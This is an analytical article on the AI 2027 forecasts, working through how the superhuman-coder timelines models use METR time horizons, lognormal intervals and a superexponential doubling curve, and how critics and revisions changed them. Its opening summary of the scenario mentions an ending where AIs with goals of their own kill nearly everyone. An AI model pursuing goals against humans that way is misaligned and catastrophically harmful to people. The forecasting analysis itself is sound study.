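# The superhuman-coder forecasts behind AI 2027: how the timelines models work and how they have changed

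## What was forecast, by whom, and with what raw material

AI 2027 is a scenario, a dated story about how artificial intelligence might develop, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo led the writing. Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full time with him, Romeo Dean helped part-time, and the writer Scott Alexander reworked the drafts to make them more engaging. In Lifland's summary on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the story starts in mid-2025 and follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads the field. By early 2026, AI help makes software research run one and a half times as fast as with humans alone. In early 2027 the systems come close to doing all of the company's coding, and about a year after coding automation the story reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every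 cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AIs with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and ends up with AIs that it can probably trust.

The group published several numerical forecasts alongside the story, covering computing power, security, the goals AIs might acquire, and the speed of progress after automation. Another, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when automated coding will arrive. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The forecast relies heavily on METR's data. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, supplied numbers for one of the forecast's two methods and a final estimate of their own.

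The story mostly came before the simulation. Lifland told AXRP that the compute forecast was ready early and went more or less straight into the story, but the timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Those later forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The year 2027 dates from early 2024, when work on the scenario began and 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all human cognitive work. METR had not yet published the trend that the forecast would rely on. A mistake in the simulation therefore does not by itself invalidate the story, and the agreement between the two is weak evidence for either, because the same small group had already settled on a date. The exercise did change at least one forecaster's view. Lifland's median for AGI moved from the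 mid-2030s to about 2031, in part because of METR's trend.

### The superhuman coder

The forecast estimates when the leading AI company will first have a *superhuman coder*, whether or not it sells access to it. Lifland and Jurkovic define this as an AI system that finishes the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster, on average, than the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies at that speed for every human research engineer it employs, using no more than 5% of its computing budget in total.

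A company with 1,000 research engineers has a superhuman coder once it can run 30,000 copies of an AI system on 5% of its compute, with each copy finishing in one working day a job that would take the company's best engineer thirty. Speed is measured by the time taken to finish the job, so a system that writes text at a human pace but wastes no effort could still qualify. The definition has separate conditions for copies and speed because thirty extra engineers could not finish a thirty-day debugging job in one day if its steps had to be done in order, while one engineer working thirty times faster could. The 5% is the share of compute that the forecasters expected AI companies to be spending on automated research around the time a superhuman coder arrived. It also limits how much compute the system can use, so one that matched the best engineer but needed half the company's chips would not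 qualify.

The coder has to cover every human researcher's area of expertise, but only for coding tasks such as implementing an experiment, not for deciding which experiments are worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least the "research taste" of a median researcher at a leading company, but their definition doesn't require it.

Although the scenario is about superintelligence, the team forecast the automation of coding separately because they expected coding to be the first part of AI research to be automated. Lifland said on AXRP that progress might become very quick once AI research is automated, because better AI would then do the research that produces still better AI. The team therefore estimated when coding would be automated, and separately how long it would take to get from there to automated research and then to AGI. Lifland said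 they had a lot of uncertainty about the feedback effects that the second estimate depends on. For the first estimate, they could extrapolate from a measured quantity with several years of history, which forecasts of advanced AI usually lack.

The whole forecast is conditional on there being no large catastrophe, no serious disruption to supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or chosen by companies.

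### METR's time horizon

A time horizon expresses an AI's ability in units of human working time. To measure this, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Sixty-six are single steps of a developer's work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Ninety-seven are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven, from the RE-Bench benchmark, are machine-learning engineering problems with eight hours allotted to each. For example, picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run many times faster on graphics chips takes eight hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of skilled people who succeeded, but METR's researchers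 had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. The longer a task takes people, the more often AIs fail at it, and for every model METR fits a curve to that decline:

P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and the function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) equal to one half. The values β and h are specific to the model. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the predicted chance of success is one half.

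Suppose a model has a horizon h of one hour and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms). The curve then gives it a 50% chance on a task that takes a person one hour, 80% on a twelve-minute task, and 20% on a five-hour task. Its 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is twelve minutes. The curve does not use the AI's own running time.

The factor of five between those two horizons is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that both doubled at nearly the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that AIs can do a task 80% of the time about 14 months, or two doublings, after they can do it half the time. Lifland and Jurkovic used the 80% horizon because they thought a system replacing a company's engineers has to be fairly reliable, and because METR already had the data. They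 started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

The trend made the measure attractive to forecasters. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about seven months over 2019 to 2025. Progress seemed faster among models released from 2024 on. Lifland and Jurkovic read a doubling time of 3.5 months from METR's plot for that period, though they noted that it had few data points. In a later revision of the paper, Kwa and colleagues gave 143 days, nearly five months, for the 2024 models, and expressed low confidence in the recent trend because it covers only seven frontier models. These figures all date from 2025, and METR has since re-measured recent models on a changed set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

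Forecasts that extend the time-horizon trend depend far more on the assumed doubling time than on the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon, which they count as 167 working hours, is eight doublings away, or about 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by 4.8 years. METR's central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029 on the long trend, while the faster 2024–2025 trend moved much of the probability into 2027 and even late 2026. In March METR had put the difference between the two trends at about two and a half years.

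Task length is also an imprecise measure because it depends on who is timed. When METR compared people on its own software repositories, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained the code, and AI success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty. Kwa and colleagues scored theirs on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear success criteria or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each extra point went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone would predict. The longer tasks in the suite average 3.2 points, while "Write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. This makes it hard to infer from a time horizon whether AI could replace engineers, though METR found that success rates on the messier and the tidier tasks had been rising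 at similar speeds.

### From intervals to a distribution of dates

For most inputs to Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines forecast, a forecaster gives an 80% interval rather than a single best guess. The true value has a 10% chance of lying below the interval and a 10% chance of lying above it. One input is the time needed to get from a capable coder at human cost and speed to the required number of copies at the required speed. Lifland's interval for it was 1 to 48 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

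The model treats an interval like this as a *lognormal* distribution, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The forecaster is then as likely to be too low by a factor of three as too high by a factor of three. This suits quantities that cannot fall below zero and that people tend to misjudge by multiples. The *median*, the value with half the probability on each side, is the geometric mean of the two bounds. For 1 and 48 months, that is the square root of 48, or 6.9 months, well below the midpoint of 24.5. The *mode*, the single most likely value, is about 0.7 months. The average is about 22 months because the small chance of a very long delay raises it.

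Each run of the simulation draws one value for each input: the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs, the current doubling time, whether doublings will get shorter or longer, the allowance for cost and speed, and the lead that companies' internal models have over their public ones. The program calculates one arrival date from these values. The forecast is the distribution of dates over many runs. Lifland used 5,000 runs for each comparison in his May 2025 update. In the method that adds up a list of remaining gaps, the draws are correlated, so when one gap proves hard in a run, the others tend to as well. This spreads the dates further apart than independent draws would.

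More runs make the curve smoother but add no information about AI, because the output is just the forecasters' own intervals, combined consistently. In a disclaimer added to the page in December 2025, the team acknowledges that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they think is unavoidable with so little evidence to extrapolate from.

The forecast dates are skewed in the same way as the inputs, because a superhuman coder can't arrive before today but could arrive arbitrarily late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 runs, 8 land in 2026, 20 in 2027, 14 in 2028 and 10 in 2029, with the other 48 scattered thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, which has the most runs, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50. In 72 of the 100 runs, the superhuman coder arrives after 2027.

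In the April 2025 run of the gaps method, Lifland's most likely year was 2027 and his median was December 2028. He told AXRP that basically everyone on the scenario team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. Most of their medians were later, and Kokotajlo's had moved somewhat past 2027 by publication. After adjustment for factors the models leave out, the final estimates for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

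AI 2027 deliberately includes some surprises, because a story that always follows the most likely next step would leave them all out. Lifland's example was an upheaval with a 3% chance of happening in any given month, which has about a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. He later thought the story probably included too few surprises.

The forecasters gave a superhuman coder less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, though much of the public argument about AI 2027 has treated the title as a prediction that one would arrive by then. The arrival date is therefore a poor early test of the forecast. The inputs are easier to check, especially how quickly time horizons are doubling and the horizon a superhuman coder would need.

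## Extending the time-horizon trend to a superhuman coder

The simpler of the two methods in the April 2025 forecast, *time-horizon extension*, turns a length of task into a date. Lifland and Jurkovic start from the 80% horizon of the best public model, choose the horizon they think a superhuman coder would need, and count the doublings in between. Multiplying that count by the doubling time gives a number of months. They then add some months for making the coder cheap and fast enough, and subtract a little because companies have better models in-house than the ones they sell:

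months = T × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon) + cost and speed − internal lead

T is the doubling time. The full model extends the basic calculation by letting T shrink or grow as horizons lengthen, and by letting AI speed up the research.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Current 80% horizon | 15 minutes, no interval | same |
| Required 80% horizon | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | about 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) |
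| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | same |
| Cost and speed | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | same |
| Internal lead | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | same |

The ranges in brackets are 80% intervals. Horizons are in working time, at 40 hours a week and 2,000 hours a year, so Lifland's ten years means 20,000 hours of one person's work. The two forecasts share every input in the table except the required horizon.

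### The inputs they agreed on

The 15 minutes is METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Unlike METR, Lifland and Jurkovic also require the AI to finish the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would. This leaves the past data unchanged, because METR spent less on running the models than human labour would have cost. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) made the condition more exact. The AI has to match the speed of the company's median employee doing similar work, and if 1% of the company's coders would be on the task, it may use 1% of the compute set aside for automation.

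For the doubling time, Lifland and Jurkovic weighed METR's long trend (seven months) and its recent one (3.5) against 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes in open-source software, since late 2023. They considered the long trend more robust but noted that the recent ones were faster. The 4.5 months is a judgement between them, with no formula behind it. (The geometric mean of 2.5 and 9 is 4.7, so a simulation that draws from the interval runs slightly slower than the headline figure.)

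For cost and speed, Lifland and Jurkovic started with Lifland's median of 6.9 months, which assumes AIs start at human cost and speed. They cut it by about half because the AIs in METR's tests were already 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average, and roughly 5 times faster. The internal lead is a guess informed by release dates. They mention a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its main training run, while xAI released Grok 3 after one month.

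The choice of 80% reliability needs more explanation, because human engineers would score lower by METR's measure. METR measures a task by how long successful people took, so equally skilled workers would finish within that time on only about half their attempts. Lifland puts the figure somewhat below half, partly because METR leaves out the people who failed, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. By that reasoning, a company could replace its engineers with an AI that succeeded 45% of the time.

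Lifland sets a higher bar because people and AIs fail differently. An engineer who misses the deadline usually finishes a bit later. He guesses that an AI that completes 40% of tasks at human cost and speed would complete only 45–50% if given ten times as long, because many of the remaining tasks are beyond it. He thinks the bar might have to be 90% or higher for AIs with such uneven skills. But he expects a superhuman coder to be better rounded, because it would be good at planning and correcting its own mistakes, so he settled on 80%.

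Lifland and Jurkovic put no uncertainty interval on the 80% reliability requirement, reasoning that a change in reliability can equally be modelled as a change in the required horizon. An 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as a 50% horizon, so requiring only 50% reliability at the same task length would bring the forecast date forward by 2.3 doublings, or ten months.

### Ten years or six weeks

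Lifland reached his ten-year figure in two steps. He first estimated that an AI would need a horizon of six months, with an interval from one week to 12 years, on the real work of an AI company, measured by how long that work takes the best people when they are strongly motivated. He thought an AI that could do six-month jobs fairly consistently should be able to automate large coding projects, and that a horizon under a week was highly unlikely to be enough.

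He then converted that into METR's units, a step that adds most of the length. METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work. Lifland guessed that the most important was poor feedback, because much real work lacks the way to check results that a benchmark task provides. METR's testers were also competent but not the best, were not always experts in the task, and had as little background as a new hire. If such a tester takes ten hours on something a staff engineer would finish in one, an AI that does it gets credit for a ten-hour task. Lifland expects the penalty for unfamiliar code, which METR had measured on its own repositories, to fade on long jobs, where a newcomer has time to learn the code. He also saw one reason to adjust in the other direction, since some of METR's automatic scoring is harsher than a real employer would be.

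Altogether, Lifland multiplied the median by 20, from six months to ten years, and the upper end by 100, from 12 years to 1,200. The 1,200-year figure puzzled readers, since nobody plans that far ahead. According to *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an AI Futures Project blog post on the method, he meant that an AI might need to score 1,200 years on METR's scale before it could handle real jobs that take a few months.

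Jurkovic made no such conversion. He started from the fact that METR's human testers, scored the same way as the AIs, have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once its own horizon reaches 90 minutes. He called ten years a sensible upper bound, but thought an AI with a one-month horizon on METR's current definition could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues.

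The 90-minute human figure is weak support for a low threshold. The AI Futures Project, which gives the figure as one hour, attributes it to testers giving up, because people won't spend months on made-up tasks for limited pay. If that is right, the figure reflects how long testers were willing to keep working, and a company's engineers are paid to keep working for longer. Jurkovic didn't rely on it heavily either, since the bottom of his interval is 16 hours, about ten times as long.

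His median is close to the one month that METR used for a different milestone, AI that transforms the economy. According to the AI Futures Project, METR had two reasons for choosing a month. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would also be better than people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee takes to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might pick up context on the job as a person does. The second reason addresses part of Lifland's worry about background knowledge, but not his worry about feedback.

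The two distributions differ substantially. If both are lognormal, Jurkovic gives about a 2% chance that the required horizon is as long as Lifland's median, and Lifland gives about a 12% chance that it is as short as Jurkovic's. But they agreed on a narrower question in the second method, where both gave 8 to 1,000 hours as the horizon for well-specified coding projects with tests supplied, measured against top experts. This suggests that they disagreed mainly about how far METR's tasks are from an engineer's job. Lifland said he put significantly more weight on the second method because it accounts for the gaps between benchmark and job explicitly, while the first includes them in the required horizon.

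### The sum for a plain exponential

With a constant doubling time and no help from AI in research, the forecast can be done on paper.

Jurkovic's 1.5-month time horizon for a superhuman coder is 240 working hours. Reaching it from a 15-minute horizon takes a 960-fold increase, or 9.9 doublings, which take 45 months at 4.5 months each. Adding 4 months for cost and speed and subtracting 1.2 for the internal lead gives about 47 months. The simulation starts in April 2025, so his superhuman coder arrives in March 2029.

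Lifland's figure of 20,000 hours is 80,000 times 15 minutes. Reaching it takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months. The same two adjustments bring the total to 76 months and the date to August 2031.

The 29-month gap between Lifland's and Jurkovic's forecasts comes entirely from the required horizon, because every other number is the same. Lifland's conversion into METR's units accounts for 19 months (a factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings). The other nine or ten come from Lifland requiring six months of real work and Jurkovic six weeks. If someone could show how a horizon on METR's tasks translates into a horizon on a company's own work, about two thirds of the disagreement would go away, even if the two still disagreed about how long an engineer's hardest jobs are.

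Raising the threshold 83-fold adds only 29 months because each doubling lengthens the time horizon by as much as all the previous ones combined. The total time is proportional to the doubling time, as in METR's own forecast. The table gives the months needed, without the two small adjustments.

| Doubling time | To 240 hours (Jurkovic) | To 20,000 hours (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 25 | 41 |
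| 3.5 months | 35 | 57 |
| 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| 5.5 months | 54 | 90 |
| 7 months | 69 | 114 |
| 9 months | 89 | 147 |

Lifland's interval for the threshold runs from one month to 1,200 years, a ratio of 14,400 to 1. At 4.5 months per doubling, going from one end to the other moves his date by 62 months. His interval for the doubling time spans a ratio of less than four to 1 but moves the date by 106 months.

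The AI Futures Project found that calculating the arrival date from the median of each input gives nearly the same result as the simulation. The required horizon is lognormally distributed, so the number of doublings is normally distributed, and multiplying it by a lognormally distributed doubling time gives a median slightly below the product of the two medians.

Lifland's full simulation of this method had a median of August 2027, four years earlier than the date calculated above. The difference comes from shrinking doubling times and AI-assisted research, which the calculation leaves out. Without them, the trend did not put a superhuman coder in 2027 at either forecaster's central values.

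### Objections to the starting horizon and the doubling time

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that every simulated run starts from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurement has a margin of error. The AI Futures Project replied that adding uncertainty here was plausible but not obviously better conceptually, and that it would not change the result much.

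The arithmetic mostly supports the reply, since halving the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes adds only one doubling, here 4.5 months. But the same measurement also helps determine the doubling time, where errors have a larger effect. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an 80% horizon of about a minute according to the AI Futures Project, and Claude reached 15 minutes some 23 months later. A trend through just those two models doubles every six months. If Claude's horizon were 7.5 minutes, the trend would double every eight months, and two extra months on each of sixteen doublings add up to nearly three years. METR fits its trend to more models than that, so in practice one bad measurement would change the doubling time less. Still, the simulation treats the starting horizon and the doubling time as unrelated, although both are estimated from the same few data points.

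The other objection was that the forecasters had estimated a doubling time "as of Mar 2025" and then extended it for years without making this clear. The AI Futures Project conceded that the write-up was not fully clear, denied that it was a misrepresentation, and added the phrase "extended as a long-term trend". By early December 2025 it had also raised its median estimate of the doubling time from 4.5 months to 5.5–6 months, and was still unsure whether the faster recent trend would last.

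That revision matters more than the change of wording. In the plain exponential case, it delays Lifland's date by 16 to 24 months and Jurkovic's by 10 to 15. The revision also fits past data better. Running a 4.5-month doubling time backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give GPT-4 a horizon of about 25 seconds, less than half of what METR measured. The AI Futures Project accepts that a recent, faster rate will fit badly several years back, and thinks this is evidence against the rate only for people who already doubt that the speedup will continue. That is reasonable, but on the plain trend the forecast depended on the rate holding for at least another four years, and the evidence for the rate covered little more than one year.

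The AI Futures Project also checked the doubling time against GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes, 0.8 doublings above Claude's. Measured from Claude's release in February, that implies a doubling time of about seven months. Measured from 1 April, when the simulation starts, the group got about four months, but it counted 3.2 months between 1 April and GPT-5's release instead of 4.2. The corrected doubling time is a little over five months. The group says this comparison was not the main reason it changed its view.

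### Whether any finite horizon is enough

Lifland and Jurkovic disagree about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs, and there may be no right answer. People don't seem to have time horizons in the way that AIs do. The AI Futures Project points out that a good programmer can write both short and long programs, while a poor one can write neither. People who struggle with a hard task usually improve with more time, but an AI working beyond its horizon gets stuck. The project attributes this difference to training. AIs practise mostly on short, easily graded tasks, because a long task such as founding a company can't be repeated a billion times in a data centre. On this view, a horizon measures how far an AI has got in acquiring general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, and there may be no particular length at which it has them all. The project rejects both a human lifespan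 and infinity as unprincipled thresholds. It says that nobody really knows the right length, and that people who are made to guess usually answer in months.

Kwa and colleagues had argued more formally that if an AI can do everything expert humans can with at least 80% success, its 80% horizon is infinite by definition, because its success rate doesn't fall below 80% at any task length. A superhuman coder is supposed to be able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer does. Taken literally, and with 80% as the pass mark, this definition implies an infinite horizon for coding.

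In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic doubted that horizons would ever become infinite. METR measures an AI's raw success rate, and people also succeed less often on longer tasks, so even a very good AI's success rate might keep falling with task length and eventually drop below 80%. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project thought infinite horizons more likely than extremely long finite ones, at least for AIs much better than people, though finite ones were still possible. Longer tasks come with a larger allowance of time and compute, so the success rate might rise with length, or fall and then level off above 80%.

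Lifland tested the idea by imagining the company's own coders working 100 times faster. If they can make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed and can tell when one has worked, each attempt needs only about a 2% chance of success for them to succeed more than 80% of the time. The same calculation for a superhuman coder, which works 30 times faster, gives about 5% per attempt. Attempts by the same coder are not independent, however, because a coder who misunderstands a problem tends to keep misunderstanding it. Lifland was also unsure whether success would rise or fall with task length, but he came away thinking infinite horizons were more likely.

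Part of the dispute is about what a horizon measures. Some people treat a task's length as a proxy for its intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps it involves, in which case some tasks will always be too hard. The AI Futures Project defines length as how long people take, so an AI has an infinite horizon if it can do any task people can, with a high enough success rate and within the limits on time and compute.

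A finite threshold is still defensible for the superhuman coder, because a company's engineers do jobs of finite length. An AI that failed on most fifty-year projects could still replace them if nobody ever assigned such projects. Lifland's original six-month threshold rests on this kind of reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't establish whether the threshold should be six months or six weeks, or one year or ten on METR's scale. In an interview with AXRP released in August 2026, Lifland said that people "disagree wildly" on the capability an automated coder needs, and named this as one of the two biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours as examples of possible thresholds. On the plain trend, each tenfold increase adds 15 months to the forecast.

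Plain exponential growth reaches only a finite horizon by any given date, so it would never produce a superhuman coder if one needed an infinite horizon. Lifland gave plain exponential growth a 45% probability and Jurkovic gave it 50%, so roughly half of the method's probability depends on a finite horizon being enough.

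## The superexponential term

Lifland and Jurkovic gave most of the remaining probability to a trend that speeds up, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. Both gave a 10% chance to a slowing trend, in which each doubling takes 10% longer. These figures exclude any help that AI gives to research, which the model adds separately in every run, so even the runs labelled exponential speed up somewhat.

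Many curves rise faster than an exponential, so the word "superexponential" doesn't specify which one a model uses. Lifland and Jurkovic described theirs in one sentence, without giving an equation or explaining the 10%. The blogger titotal (2025) worked out the equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Let T0 be the time the first doubling takes, and a the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The next doubling takes (1 − a) × T0, the one after that (1 − a)² × T0, and so on. With Lifland and Jurkovic's values, 4.5 months and 0.1, the first three doublings take 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65 months. The total time for n doublings is a geometric series, which has a simple sum:

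t = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) ÷ a

Solving for n, and putting the result into H = H0 × 2ⁿ, where H0 is the starting horizon, gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − a × t ÷ T0)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − a))

When a is 0.1, the exponent is −6.58. The bracket falls steadily from one to zero, and raising a number that approaches zero to a negative power gives a result that grows without limit. The horizon therefore becomes infinite when t = T0 ÷ a, which is 45 months, or January 2029 counting from April 2025. After that the formula is meaningless. titotal, a computational physicist, entered the year 2030 and got a complex number.

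As titotal accepts, this doesn't by itself make the curve wrong, because each run stops using the curve at the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's 20,000 hours is 16.3 doublings away. Since 0.9 to the power 16.3 is 0.18, those doublings take 82% of the 45 months, or 37 months. Jurkovic's 240 hours is 9.9 doublings away and takes 29 months. After the same two small adjustments, one for cost and speed and one for the internal lead, the dates are December 2027 for Jurkovic and August 2028 for Lifland, compared with March 2029 and August 2031 on the plain trend.

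The table gives the months needed for other values of a, without the two adjustments and with a first doubling of 4.5 months throughout.

| Each doubling takes | To 240 hours (Jurkovic) | To 20,000 hours (Lifland) | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 | never |
| the same time | 45 | 73 | never |
| 1% less | 43 | 68 | 450 |
| 5% less | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 8% less | 32 | 42 | 56 |
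| 10% less | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% less | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| 20% less | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

Growth is superexponential even if each doubling takes only 1% less time than the last, but Lifland pointed out on AXRP that there aren't enough doublings for such a small change to compound. The size of the reduction therefore matters as much as whether there is one. Raising it from 5% to 15% brings Lifland's date forward by almost two years, yet the April simulation used exactly 10% in every superexponential run. titotal thought it "crazy" to put no uncertainty on one of the most influential numbers in the model.

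The first doubling time did have an interval, 2.5 to 9 months, and the time until the horizon becomes infinite is proportional to it. The horizon becomes infinite in May 2027 at the low end of the interval and in October 2032 at the high end.

The required horizon, by contrast, has little effect on the date when the trend accelerates. Lifland's threshold is 83 times Jurkovic's, which separates their dates by 29 months on the plain trend but only 8 on the accelerating one. This is an advantage if the curve is right, because nobody knows the right threshold. But it also means that the date depends almost entirely on two judgements, the first doubling time and the 10% by which each successive doubling shortens, which is a problem for anyone who doubts the curve.

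### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The infinity date, T0 ÷ a, doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. However many doublings a run needs, they all fit into 45 months, because each is shorter than the last by the same proportion. A lower starting horizon adds doublings, but the first one still takes 4.5 months. titotal gave the example of an AI that starts with a horizon of one nanosecond and needs one of a trillion years. On this curve, it still gets there before the end of 2029.

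titotal reports that a Reddit user, mambo-12345, tried something similar on the simulation itself, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon can't do anything, so a forecast that gives it a fair chance of replacing a company's engineers within a couple of years is flawed.

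The new starting point is 60 billion times lower, or 36 doublings. On a plain trend of 4.5 months per doubling, those would take 13 years. On the accelerating curve, they add 8 months to Lifland's 37 months and 15 months to Jurkovic's 29. This probably explains why the median and the peak behaved differently. The plain and slowing runs, more than half of the total, moved far into the future, and the median moved with them. The accelerating runs stayed bunched before their infinity dates, and the earliest of those dates belong to runs that drew a short doubling time and a lot of help from AI.

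The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which moves the whole curve to the right. It argued that the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable the AIs are, and so on their current horizon, rather than on the date. If doublings shorten by 10% as horizons grow, they must have been longer at shorter horizons.

This answer can be checked with the formula, in which each doubling takes 1 ÷ 0.9 times as long as the one after it. At 15 nanoseconds, a single doubling would take 16 years, and getting from there to 15 minutes would take 159 years. Shifting the curve in this way removes the absurd result.

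The reply answers the nanosecond case well, but if the doubling time belongs to a particular horizon, then an ordinary error in measuring the horizon should also change the doubling time. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 7.5 minutes, one doubling below the measured value. Shifting the curve to match would delay everything by the five months that the earlier doubling takes. In the simulation, the same change to an accelerating run would delay Lifland's date by less than one month.

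### Whether long tasks are easier to add

Lifland and Jurkovic's main argument for superexponential growth in April 2025 was that, for a person, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They were unsure whether this applies to AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They noted that the trend might even slow if reaching each longer horizon required a lot of training on tasks of that length.

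Elsewhere in AI 2027 there is a rough number for the same idea, that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. titotal checked this against the 10% and found that it fits. Each of those steps is between five and six doublings, and after six doublings at 10% the doubling time has fallen to 53% of what it was. By the same arithmetic, the step from one month to two should take about 60% as long as the step from one day to two. (titotal's text has "60% easier", which overstates the saving.)

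titotal doubted that the claim was true for people and doubted it even more for language models. Short tasks come with many more examples and tutorials than long ones. An amateur could get through a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, while a one-year job needs someone with years of experience. For models that learn from enormous amounts of data, the shortage of long examples should matter even more. titotal admitted to having no experience of AI laboratories, and suggested that the forecasters find an actual measurement of difficulty to support the claim.

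They haven't done that, but they have explained the idea better. In its reply, the AI Futures Project divides skills into two simplified groups, specialised knowledge and what it calls long-horizon agency. Someone doing a job that takes months splits it into parts and tries one. If that works, they move on, and if it fails, they try again or change the plan. Doing this well takes planning, a sense of which directions are promising, and an ability to notice mistakes. These skills are needed at every level of the job.

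On this argument, going from a one-minute horizon to a two-minute one mostly requires learning many unrelated facts and techniques, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires getting a little better at planning and correction, which help everywhere. On AXRP, Lifland added that such an improvement helps with many steps within one task as well as with many different tasks. He also admitted that he had struggled to state the argument in a formally sound way.

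The AI Futures Project makes the same point with Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg needed to program, raise money, hire people and know which of these to do next, but he didn't need a separate skill of planning twenty years ahead. On this view, an AI needs more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both are roughly 100,000-fold increases.

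This is a plausible reason to expect doublings to get easier eventually, but it doesn't address titotal's point about data. The project's own explanation for AIs' limited horizons, that long tasks are hard to practise, partly supports that point. Planning skills learned on day-long jobs may carry over to year-long ones. If they don't carry over well, each extension of the horizon needs training on tasks that are scarcer and slower to grade, which could slow the trend.

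The argument also doesn't determine when the acceleration starts. From his own coding experience, Lifland guessed that it would become substantial at horizons between weeks and months. He reasoned that a four-month project involves much more planning and correction than a one-month project, and that this difference is smaller between a four-hour and a one-hour job. AIs in April 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes.

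He later tested the 10% against his own intuitions by estimating how hard various horizon extensions were relative to one another, without knowing what his answers would imply for the curve. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling would be about 7% shorter than the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 30%. His estimates therefore suggest that the curve accelerates too much at short horizons and too little at long ones.

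The effect on the date is smaller than those numbers suggest. If each doubling shortens by 7% until the horizon reaches four weeks and by 30% after that, Lifland's threshold takes 39 months to reach instead of 37, and Jurkovic's takes 33 instead of 29. The slower early doublings and faster later ones nearly cancel out, provided the first doubling still takes 4.5 months. Lifland tried other functions but found none that was similarly simple and matched his intuitions better, so the project kept the constant percentage for its December 2025 model, with a median of 8% per doubling.

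### The argument from infinite horizons

The AI Futures Project and METR's researchers have both argued that a sufficiently capable AI has an infinite time horizon. If so, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. titotal noted that this was the April forecast's only argument for a curve that goes to infinity, and that the forecasters hadn't fully endorsed it, writing that it was unclear how relevant it was to the range of horizons they were forecasting. By December, the AI Futures Project had made it one of the two main reasons for the superexponential term.

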